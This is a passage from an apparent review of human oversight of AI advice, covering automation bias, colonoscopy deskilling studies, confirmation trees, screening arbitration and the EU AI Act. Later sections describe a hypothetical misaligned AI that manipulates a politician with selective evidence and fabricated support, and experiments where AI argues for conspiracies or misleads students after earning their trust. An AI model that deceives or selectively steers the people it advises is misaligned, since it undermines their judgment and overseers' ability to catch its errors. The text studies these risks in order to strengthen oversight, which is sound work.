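### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

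The judges and screeners rejected a good deal of advice, and the screeners rejected faulty advice more often than sound advice. An overseer relying on laboratory studies of automation bias would instead expect professionals to follow wrong advice most of the time, as radiologists and teachers often did in experiments with planted errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a possible reason. Most experiments on automation bias use diagnostic tasks, in which the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. People tend to reject algorithms more often when the task is predicting what someone will do, where even a good algorithm is often visibly wrong. Judging whether an AI agent will misbehave next month is closer to predicting what a defendant will do, so results from courts may transfer better to that kind of oversight than to more diagnostic work, such as checking a contract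 for a faulty clause.

Findings also differ on how well people choose when to reject advice. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 87% of changed verdicts were helpful, whereas most judges' overrides made outcomes worse. Participants in the experiment could see both photographs, while the judges had to predict behaviour weeks or months ahead, often from the same report that contained the recommendation. Because of selective labels, the judges also never learned about some of their mistakes.

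Accountability may also work differently outside the laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias, and they consider this encouraging for officials who work in public. But in the study of elections, public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more. Experimenters can hold people responsible for accuracy, while voters may mainly punish judges for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime.

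### Colonoscopy after AI became routine

Researchers can use colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, to study whether months of working with AI change what people can do without it. Experiments that last an hour cannot show this. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspected ones on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

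Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| Period and condition | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
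| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), more than chance would readily explain. But the examinations involved different patients, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so the rate could have fallen because doctors overlooked more adenomas or because patients had fewer.

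The decline in detection may reflect a change in which patients were examined. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients. Centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

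Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the heavier workload might have tired or rushed the doctors. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Doctors used to on-screen markings might search less actively on days without them, much as students in the flight simulator overlooked events that the computer did not flag. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as a way of generating hypotheses.

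A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the rate of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after the AI period were nearly the same.

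The trial suggests that a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. It also has its own confounder. The less experienced doctors had been in the study about 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing detectable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

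Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it for a sustained period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons in that time. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish finding as an early signal from a single study, which seems right.

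### A baseline that moves

If unaided judgment declines, measurements of how much an AI helps become unreliable. In the Polish centres, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, so the AI appears useful. But detection with AI was also 3.1 points lower than detection before the centres introduced AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a decline could explain part of the benefit that AI shows in randomised trials, where the doctors in the comparison group may already be used to working with it.

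The same thing could happen with raters. If their unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the break-even ratio would fall from 4 to 2.3. An AI adviser that did not improve could pass the test more easily each year because the raters were getting worse.

Disagreement also becomes less informative as the rater's accuracy falls. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the rater's. A rater who is 80% accurate disagrees with it in 26% of cases, and the AI is wrong in 31% of those. If the rater's accuracy falls to 70%, the rater disagrees in 34% of cases but the AI is wrong in only 21% of those, so the overseer has more disagreements to investigate and finds fewer errors.

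Raters could also become less useful as an independent check in a way that is harder to notice. If they absorb the AI's way of judging, they will disagree with it less, including when it is wrong. Their unaided accuracy may even rise on the cases the AI gets right, and an overseer could mistake this for better training.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people can reasonably stop practising a task that a tool does reliably, if institutions preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or gives misleading results. They propose measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. The unaided measurement is most useful to an overseer if it includes some people who have never worked with the assistant, because comparing them with regular users would help show whether the users' judgment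 has shifted.

People who can judge well without AI may become hard to find. Trainees who learn a task with AI from the start may never develop measurable unaided skill, and even experts never had much unaided skill at reviewing a contract of several thousand pages. Their verdicts with the assistant switched off would then be too poor to serve as a standard for judging the AI.

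## Procedures that act on a disagreement

As long as people can still judge cases without AI help, an overseer can keep their verdicts separate from the AI's and act only when the two differ. Depending on the procedure, either another person then judges the case or the first person reviews it again.

### A second person breaks the tie

In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that verdict is final. Unlike confidence-based routing, which calls in people when the AI is unsure, the tree brings in a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI, even if the AI is confident.

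Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets. Four are medical (two on skin cancer and two on growths seen during colonoscopy) and three use online reviews, including one on spotting fake hotel reviews. The others cover deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. Together, the ten datasets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when pooled.

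The comparison simulated the tree using every possible pair of unaided verdicts that people had already given. In live use, a tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, which might change how they judged it. The tree also costs more, since it needs a second person in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison doesn't show whether the same money would be better spent another way, such as on a second opinion from another person with AI advice.

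Suppose people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second and third cover cases where only the person or only the AI is right, respectively, and the tiebreaker agrees with whichever is right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right 92.8% of the time and needs a tiebreaker in 26% of cases.

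It follows from the formula that the tree beats the AI alone only while

[p/(1 − p)]² > q/(1 − q).

If people are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the tree improves on any AI that is right less than about 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1). If people are right 60% of the time, that limit falls to 69%. So a tree that helps today could reduce accuracy once the AI improves.

The independence of people's verdicts from the AI's also matters. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. But in the paper's simulations, when people's verdicts closely tracked the AI's, the tree did not beat both the AI and the majority vote at any combination of accuracies.

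### Telling good advice from bad, and following it at all

For a person who judges first and then sees the AI's answer, the corresponding formula is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH,

where *H* is the share of right opposing advice that the person adopts and *F* is the share of wrong opposing advice. Berger and colleagues analyse these two rates with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. It turns them into two other measures:

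d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. *Discrimination*, d′, is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. *Response bias*, c, is a general reluctance to follow advice. It is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for those who tend to accept it.

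Across the ten datasets, *H* was 34% and *F* was 20%. That gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so participants were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to follow either. The same calculation gives a d′ of 1.2 for the face-matching experiment where people saw the model's answer only after a disagreement.

The tiebreakers never saw any advice, but their verdicts can be scored the same way. They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of −0.3. On these averages, the tiebreakers were hardly better than the advised people at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The main difference was that they sided with the AI more often, which raised their accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements.

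People who saw the AI's advice could have gained almost as much accuracy by copying it more readily. But an overseer gets separate evidence only from a tiebreaker who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

If each case has two possible answers, the published averages also imply that the AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%.

| What happened after the disagreement | Share of all cases | Final verdict right |
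|---|---|---|
| Advised person changed their verdict | 10% | 73% |
| Advised person kept their verdict | 24% | 43% |
| Tiebreaker sided with the AI | 22% | 68% |
| Tiebreaker sided with the first person | 12% | 50% |

When people kept their verdict against the AI's advice, they were wrong more often than right, so holding firm was not a sign of being correct. This doesn't mean that they should always have given way, because the result depends on the AI having been right in about 62% of disagreements.

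The last row shows that when two people who had seen no advice both disagreed with the AI, they were right only half the time. With independent errors, the figure would have been about 60% at these levels of accuracy, so people seem to have shared some mistakes that the AI did not make.

On the same averages, the tree was about 77% accurate overall, as was the AI. The tree's advantage over advice came mostly from getting closer to the AI's accuracy, although results varied between datasets.

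### Where the tree does worse

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people. An overseer looking for the AI's mistakes should therefore check the recorded disagreements, because the tree's final verdict will often repeat the AI's error.

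Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The tree did better than explained advice in 11 of them, about the same in two and worse in three. All three were on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a tiebreaker on that task would be little better than chance.

The choice of tiebreaker matters even on easier tasks. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by unaided accuracy in the datasets that tested the same people with and without advice. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for first judges in the bottom third and by 5.6 points for those in the top third. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. An organisation with a few excellent judges should probably save them for disputed cases.

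### Asking the same person to look again

A response that takes less work is to show the disagreement to the person who made the first judgment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes German breast-screening centres that did this. Two radiologists usually read each woman's scans separately. If a radiologist using the AI software read a scan as normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change or keep the verdict.

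At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women:

- The AI rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious.
- An alert appeared for 2,233 of these, because a radiologist had read them as normal.
- Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%.
- After a conference of radiologists had discussed the accepted cases, 541 women came back for more tests, and 204 had cancer.

About 38% of these recalls found a cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. Eisemann and colleagues count these 204 cancers as ones that radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the other radiologist reading the scan might have caught some of them.

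The break-even ratio would be the wrong standard here because it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary test as equally bad, when a missed cancer is far worse. Nobody found a cancer in 873 of the 1,077 cases with changed verdicts, so about four in five changes were harmful if each is counted only as right or wrong. But the conference stopped 536 of the changed cases before they affected the women.

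It is too early to say how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to determine this from two to three years of follow-up.

The first verdicts were also not fully unaided. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, so the lack of a tag was itself a hint. Radiologists could also choose when to use the software, and some used it for the tagged scans and switched to another program for the rest. The researchers had to correct their analysis for this. After the correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. That result reflects the combined effect of the tags and the alerts.

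### Arbitration between two readers

Screening programmes were settling disagreements between human readers long before they had AI. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports the outcomes of 815 disputed cases at one British unit. Arbitrators recalled 312 of the women, and 40 had cancer. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), a larger audit, reports 128 cancers among 5,635 disputed cases, or 3.6% of all the cancers in the audit. Most disputes are therefore false alarms, but a unit that ignored them would miss some cancers.

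Arbitration works only if readers record their disagreements. In some English centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and in others the software hides it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Showing the decision therefore seems to have removed about one in seven of these disagreements before an arbitrator could consider them. Centres weren't assigned at random, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the decision was hidden, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap.

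In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of replacing the second reader with an AI. They used old scans of 45,602 women and took the reference labels from 39 months of follow-up. Pairs of readers, who could see the AI's markings, arbitrated the disputed cases and, at one of the two centres, every proposed recall. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 mistaken recalls, but also 93 of its correct ones.

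When arbitrators overruled the AI, they were right 96% of the time. But of the 93 cancers they wrongly dismissed, 80 were ones that the original screening had missed and that appeared only later, which are the cases where an AI can add the most. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that women developed between screenings, but only 9% were still flagged after arbitration. Some of these decisions were understandable, because in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place.

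Using the AI halved the number of initial human readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% saving in reading time overall, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

Other screening studies hide the AI's opinion for longer. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, neither the two readers nor the arbitrator could see it. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's markings. This design records a complete human decision before the AI can influence it, and adds a further review only for possible misses.

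### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in policing, employment and medicine. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Awareness alone may achieve little, since teaching students about automation bias in the flight-simulator experiments reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

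The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

This differs from the hybrid confirmation tree in two ways. The two people check a match the system has already proposed, so their judgments are assisted. Both must also agree before anyone acts, which guards against false matches but not missed ones. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, both would confirm only 4% if their errors were independent. But if the same resemblance fools both of them, they could both confirm close to 20%. The article requires them to verify the match "separately", but doesn't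 require either person to compare the faces before learning that the system found a match.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

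### How an overseer could measure changed verdicts

None of these procedures measures how often an assistant changes people's verdicts for better or worse. Even the 34% and 20% from Berger and colleagues are partly inferred. For four of the ten datasets, different people judged with and without advice, and the researchers estimated adoption from the gap between the groups. Where the advised group was further from the AI than the unadvised group, the researchers counted adoption as zero. With small groups, chance will produce gaps in both directions, so counting only those towards the AI tends to make adoption look more common than it was.

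A better measurement starts with a random sample of ordinary cases. The overseer should draw the sample, because people who choose when to use an assistant may choose the easy cases, as some of the German radiologists did. Raters first judge every case alone and submit a verdict that they can't edit and the assistant can't access. The overseer then randomly splits the cases in half. Raters judge all the cases again, but see the AI's advice for only one half. The other half measures how often people change their minds without advice.

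An alternative is to leave a gap between the two judgments. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* read the same examinations without AI and with it, six weeks apart. The gap makes people less likely to repeat a verdict from memory, but their skill or standards may shift in the meantime. Making both judgments on the same day avoids such shifts, but people who have already committed to an answer may respond differently to the AI's advice.

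*Adjudicators*, who are more skilled judges or have more time, then supply reference labels for some of the cases. They should reach their own answer before seeing either verdict, and should not know which one was assisted. Otherwise, their trust or distrust of the AI may bias them for or against the assisted verdict. Adjudicators who use the same assistant would tend to repeat its errors and score harmful changes as helpful.

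### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an overseer samples 1,000 yes/no cases and splits them evenly. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

| | Second look with advice | Second look without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 |
| Verdicts changed | 80 | 25 |
| Wrong to right | 56 | 13 |
| Right to wrong | 24 | 12 |
| Change in accuracy, points | +6.4 | +0.2 |

Raters without advice changed 5% of their verdicts, so ordinary inconsistency could account for about 25 of the 80 changes in the group that received advice. Changes from inconsistency add almost nothing to accuracy because the helpful and harmful ones nearly cancel out. The advice therefore raised accuracy by about 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10.

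The overseer also recorded the AI's own answers. In the group with advice, the raters' first verdicts differed from the AI's in 130 cases, and this example assumes for simplicity that all 80 changes were to the AI's answer. Adjudicators labeled all 130 cases and found that the AI was right in 90 and the rater in 40. Raters had adopted the AI's answer in 56 of the 90 cases where it was right (62%) and in 24 of the 40 where it was wrong (60%). They could hardly tell good advice from bad, and accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than they were.

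The adjudicators also label 100 of the 370 cases where the rater and the AI agreed from the start, and find three shared errors. That suggests about 11 shared errors in all 370 cases and, with the 40 AI errors that unaided raters had disagreed with, about 51 AI errors in total. Seeing the AI's advice made the raters more accurate, but they still disagreed with only 16 of its errors, which made their disagreement much less useful for finding its mistakes.

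A sample this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. With only 40 cases of wrong opposing advice, the true gap between the two adoption rates could be almost 20 points in either direction. The number of shared errors could be anywhere from about 2 to 31. An overseer who needs better estimates could label more agreed cases or collect extra disagreements, as long as they keep the extra disagreements out of the estimate of ordinary accuracy.

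### Cost, contamination and missing labels

The example takes 2,000 verdicts from raters and labels for 255 cases (the 130 disagreements, the 100 agreed cases and the 25 changes made without advice). With three adjudicators labeling each case, the total is 2,765 judgments. This is a lot of work for 1,000 cases but little for an assistant that handles 100,000. Running the hybrid confirmation tree on all 100,000 would take 26,000 tiebreaks at the same rate of disagreement. But the measurement has to be repeated whenever the assistant, the raters or the mix of cases changes much.

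Truly unaided verdicts are also getting harder to find. Raters who have used the assistant for months may have come to judge as it does, as the Dane County judges may have with the bail algorithm. Raters working from home can consult a chatbot, and web searches often return AI-written answers. An overseer can ask everyone what tools they used and include some newcomers to the assistant, but newcomers also differ from experienced raters in skill. Some contamination will go unnoticed, and it will usually make the AI's influence look smaller than it is.

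Without reference labels, an overseer can still count changed verdicts and compare the count with ordinary inconsistency, but can't tell helpful changes from harmful ones. Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, as it did for the screened women. For other tasks, the overseer can mix in cases with known answers or check parts of an answer, such as whether a quoted source exists. The known cases may be easier than the ones that matter, however.

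Asking more unaided people is an unreliable way to test whether advice mostly corrects errors. The test assumes that, if it does, new judges will agree more often with the changed verdicts than with the ones they replaced. But when people share a mistake, new judges may reject a correction, and they can also favor a change that introduced an error. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, a second unaided person sided with the AI slightly more than half the time. A vote among such judges would have scored many harmful changes as helpful.

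A random sample is also a weak defence against an adviser that rarely misleads people. If it misleads them in one case in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of containing an example.

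## When the unaided judgment should take priority

When the aided and unaided verdicts differ and there is no reference label, an overseer still has to act on one of them. The choice depends partly on what the verdict is for. Good advice helps if the verdict should reflect what a well-informed person would conclude, but the same advice is a risk if the verdict should protect against an AI that misleads people.

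### What a fully informed person would say

Shah and colleagues set the judgment of a fully informed person as the goal for amplified oversight. Someone who has spent five minutes reading an AI's explanation is still far from fully informed. Their unaided and assisted judgments are both rough estimates of what a fully informed person would say, and the assisted one is better only if the AI's advice informed them more than it misled them.

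The AI may also be unable to explain some of its reasons. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI might rely on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts that have no short description in ordinary language. A model trained on millions of scans could correctly judge that a patient is at risk but be unable to give a reason that a doctor could check. The doctor would then have to either keep the unaided judgment and ignore good evidence, or change it and defer to the model.

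Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training an AI to predict what a person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. For a yes/no question, the training works like this:

1. One model, the predictor, gives the probability that a person will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. A second model, the arguer, writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction.
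3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop moving.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final answer. Training rewards the predictor for having predicted it and the arguer for having moved the predictions.

Developers then discard the arguer and put their questions to the predictor.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if something happens. Suppose a share in "the person will say yes" costs 40 cents, and a trader knows an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 70%. The trader can buy shares, present the argument and expect to gain 30 cents on each. Once the price is stable, no trader has an argument left that would move it. The price should then be close to what the person would believe after hearing every argument, even if nobody has presented them all.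 This requires an arguer that maximises only the current step's reward, because one that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces.

A stable prediction can still be wrong because, as Hubinger concedes, people may find some false arguments more convincing than the true ones. The procedure discourages a false argument only if the arguer can later gain by rebutting it. If the person finds the false argument more convincing than every rebuttal, the predictions settle on the wrong answer and look as stable as they would on the right one. Hubinger hopes to reduce this risk by letting the arguer question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings to expose their lies.

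Even when a convincing rebuttal exists, it may be too long for anyone to follow. One reply to Hubinger gives the example of adding a long list of numbers when the person can check only one small addition at a time. With 1,000 numbers, two debaters who disagree about the total can narrow their dispute to half the list, then a quarter, and in about ten steps reach an addition the person can check. In market making, the person has to work out the total from the arguments, which would take about 1,000 additions.

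Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with two copies of the same model, one predicting and one arguing. Accuracy was higher than for the model's first answer in 58 of 80 combinations of model and task, and lower in the other 22. GPT-4.1, for example, gained 2.5 points on questions about common misconceptions and lost 1.2 on common-sense questions. No people took part, so the experiment did not test whether a model can predict a person's settled opinion. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both models act in good faith.

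### Whether people recover from a false argument

Experiments on conspiracy theories give some direct evidence about rebuttals. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory rose 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. People who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell 19.2 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started.

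This partly supports Hubinger's hope, because the rebuttals more than undid the effect of the false arguments. But the second AI argued last, and people knew by then that the first had deceived them. In market making, nobody would tell the person which arguments were dishonest. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than other participants rated the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5).

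### An adviser that selects the evidence

An adviser can mislead people without lying, by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. A forum post from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI once warned against an infrastructure bill. The politician ignored the warning, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. An AI-generated think-tank report and a large number of letters, many of them also AI-generated, seem to support the claim. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI gives only weak ones.

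The post assumes AIs that outperform people at all remote work, and developers who have taken no precautions. A critic replied that less powerful AIs would resemble today's technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field without wrecking democracies. With the most capable AIs, the critic thought the danger was that people would be tempted to defer to them on every question, much more because of their competence than their persuasive skill. The post's author answered that when human advisers are biased, decision-makers still do most of the checking themselves, whereas an AI would summarise many of the documents and conversations they would need to check its advice.

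If this argument is right, the politician's unaided judgment is a safeguard only if it rests on information the AI did not select. An opinion formed over years of working with the human adviser would qualify, but one formed after a month of AI-written summaries would not, even if the politician wrote it down before asking the AI anything.

Choosing which true claims to present probably shifts beliefs somewhat on its own. In another experiment by Costello and colleagues, a standard version of GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points without that instruction. The share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, so most of the remaining effect may have come from claims that were roughly true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a study of almost 77,000 people in which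 AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with checkable claims. Only 19% of the claims in that study were mostly inaccurate.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when an AI earns people's trust and then misleads them. In one experiment, students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer, so any student who changed their answer went from right to wrong. The table gives the share of students who did.

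| AI's record on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answer after each question | Students never saw the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who knew that the AI had been right four times were the easiest to mislead. Students who never saw the correct answers did not become warier of an AI that was always wrong, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Conversation made a large difference, since a one-line message alone giving the wrong answer changed only 17% of answers overall.

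The researchers chose a question that each student had already got right, so these figures don't mean that unaided answers are usually better. But an overseer can't rely on raters to notice a hostile adviser. In an earlier experiment, students whose AI was wrong on the first four questions, and who saw the correct answers, realised that it was unreliable. When asked why, though, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

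### Questions about values

Some questions, such as whether an AI should volunteer bad news that a patient has not asked about, depend on what people value. Bridgers, Jain and their colleagues argued in a forum discussion of their work at DeepMind that people are by definition the source of information about human values. They accepted that an individual can be wrong about what their own values imply, but claimed that an AI's action does not match human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging it.

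A commenter replied that people are too inconsistent for this plan to work. Their conclusions change with what they have read and how someone frames an argument, and it is unclear whether a snap judgment is a mistake to correct or part of what a person cares about. The commenter would prefer an AI to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. If the AI could predict well enough what a committee would say about a proposal, the committee would not need to meet, and the AI would have fewer chances to manipulate its members.

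Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the AI's predictions were accurate without asking people. This reply seems strong, and it also applies to Hubinger's predictor. But it does not favour unaided judgment in particular, because Bridgers and colleagues want people to have AI help with questions about values. In their example, people answer questions about what they want, an AI drafts rules for its own conduct, and people criticise the draft. The AI can then point out criticisms that contradict each other, and someone who withdraws one as a result may have understood their own values better.

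Better information won't settle every disagreement about values. Voudouris and colleagues list biased, context-dependent judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Better conditions for judging might reduce the bias, but two people could still disagree after hearing every argument. A commenter on market making asked how the predictor would handle a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" if the person judging were an educated person in 1690. People have argued about that question for more than 300 years without settling it.

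### Whether deferring harms the person who defers

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deferring to a machine can be wrong for reasons other than accuracy. They regard it as negligent not to look at evidence against the machine's advice, but their main concern is people who do consider that evidence and follow the machine anyway.

Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees irregular edges on a lung nodule, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and concludes that the patient needs more tests. The software labels the nodule benign, and the radiologist discharges the patient because the software seems more authoritative. On one account of autonomy, the radiologist is not acting autonomously, because the discharge contradicts the radiologist's own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't cover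 someone who is unsure and reasonably trusts the software more.

They also argue that institutions can weaken people's sense that they have the authority to decide, for instance by demanding a long justification for every override. When a decision could lead to someone's death, the person making it owes a reason specific to that case, which requires more than saying that the system is usually reliable.

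People sometimes act against their own assessments. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game in which Klingbeil and colleagues asked players to judge, from another player's past choices, whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

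A patient might reasonably object that a correct diagnosis matters more than the radiologist's autonomy. If the software is usually right when it disagrees with the radiologist, its label is strong evidence about the individual patient as well as about patients in general. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify.

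Jovchevski and colleagues also mix accuracy with agency when they use an experiment with 28 pathologists. The pathologists dropped their own estimates in favour of the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias. But if deferring to the AI harms a person's agency, it does so in all 67 cases, including the 29 where the estimate improved.

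The argument is a good reason to make people form and explain their own view, but not to give that view priority. A person can also take responsibility for a decision after weighing the advice and accepting it.

### Conditions for giving it priority

An overseer needs conditions they can use before anyone knows the right answer. Each condition below is a reason to favour the unaided judgment, but each has exceptions.

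The most obvious reason to give unaided judgment priority is demonstrated competence. On the sentences where DeepMind's AI fact-checker was least confident, the majority vote of unaided raters was more accurate than the AI, so the raters deserved priority. But general competence is not enough. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people were usually right unaided, yet most of the verdicts they changed after seeing advice were improvements. Priority should depend on how often people are right when they disagree with the adviser, and an overseer has to keep measuring this in case people lose skill.

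Confidence is a poor measure of competence. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence was 64 out of 100, but they answered only 49% of two-option questions correctly. Still, people do seem to judge advice better when they are confident. On the first question they discussed, always one they felt sure about, students in the first two experiments gave up 84% of their wrong answers and 57% of their right ones when the AI disagreed. On the questions they were least sure about, students in the first experiment gave up 76% of their wrong answers and 82% of their right ones.

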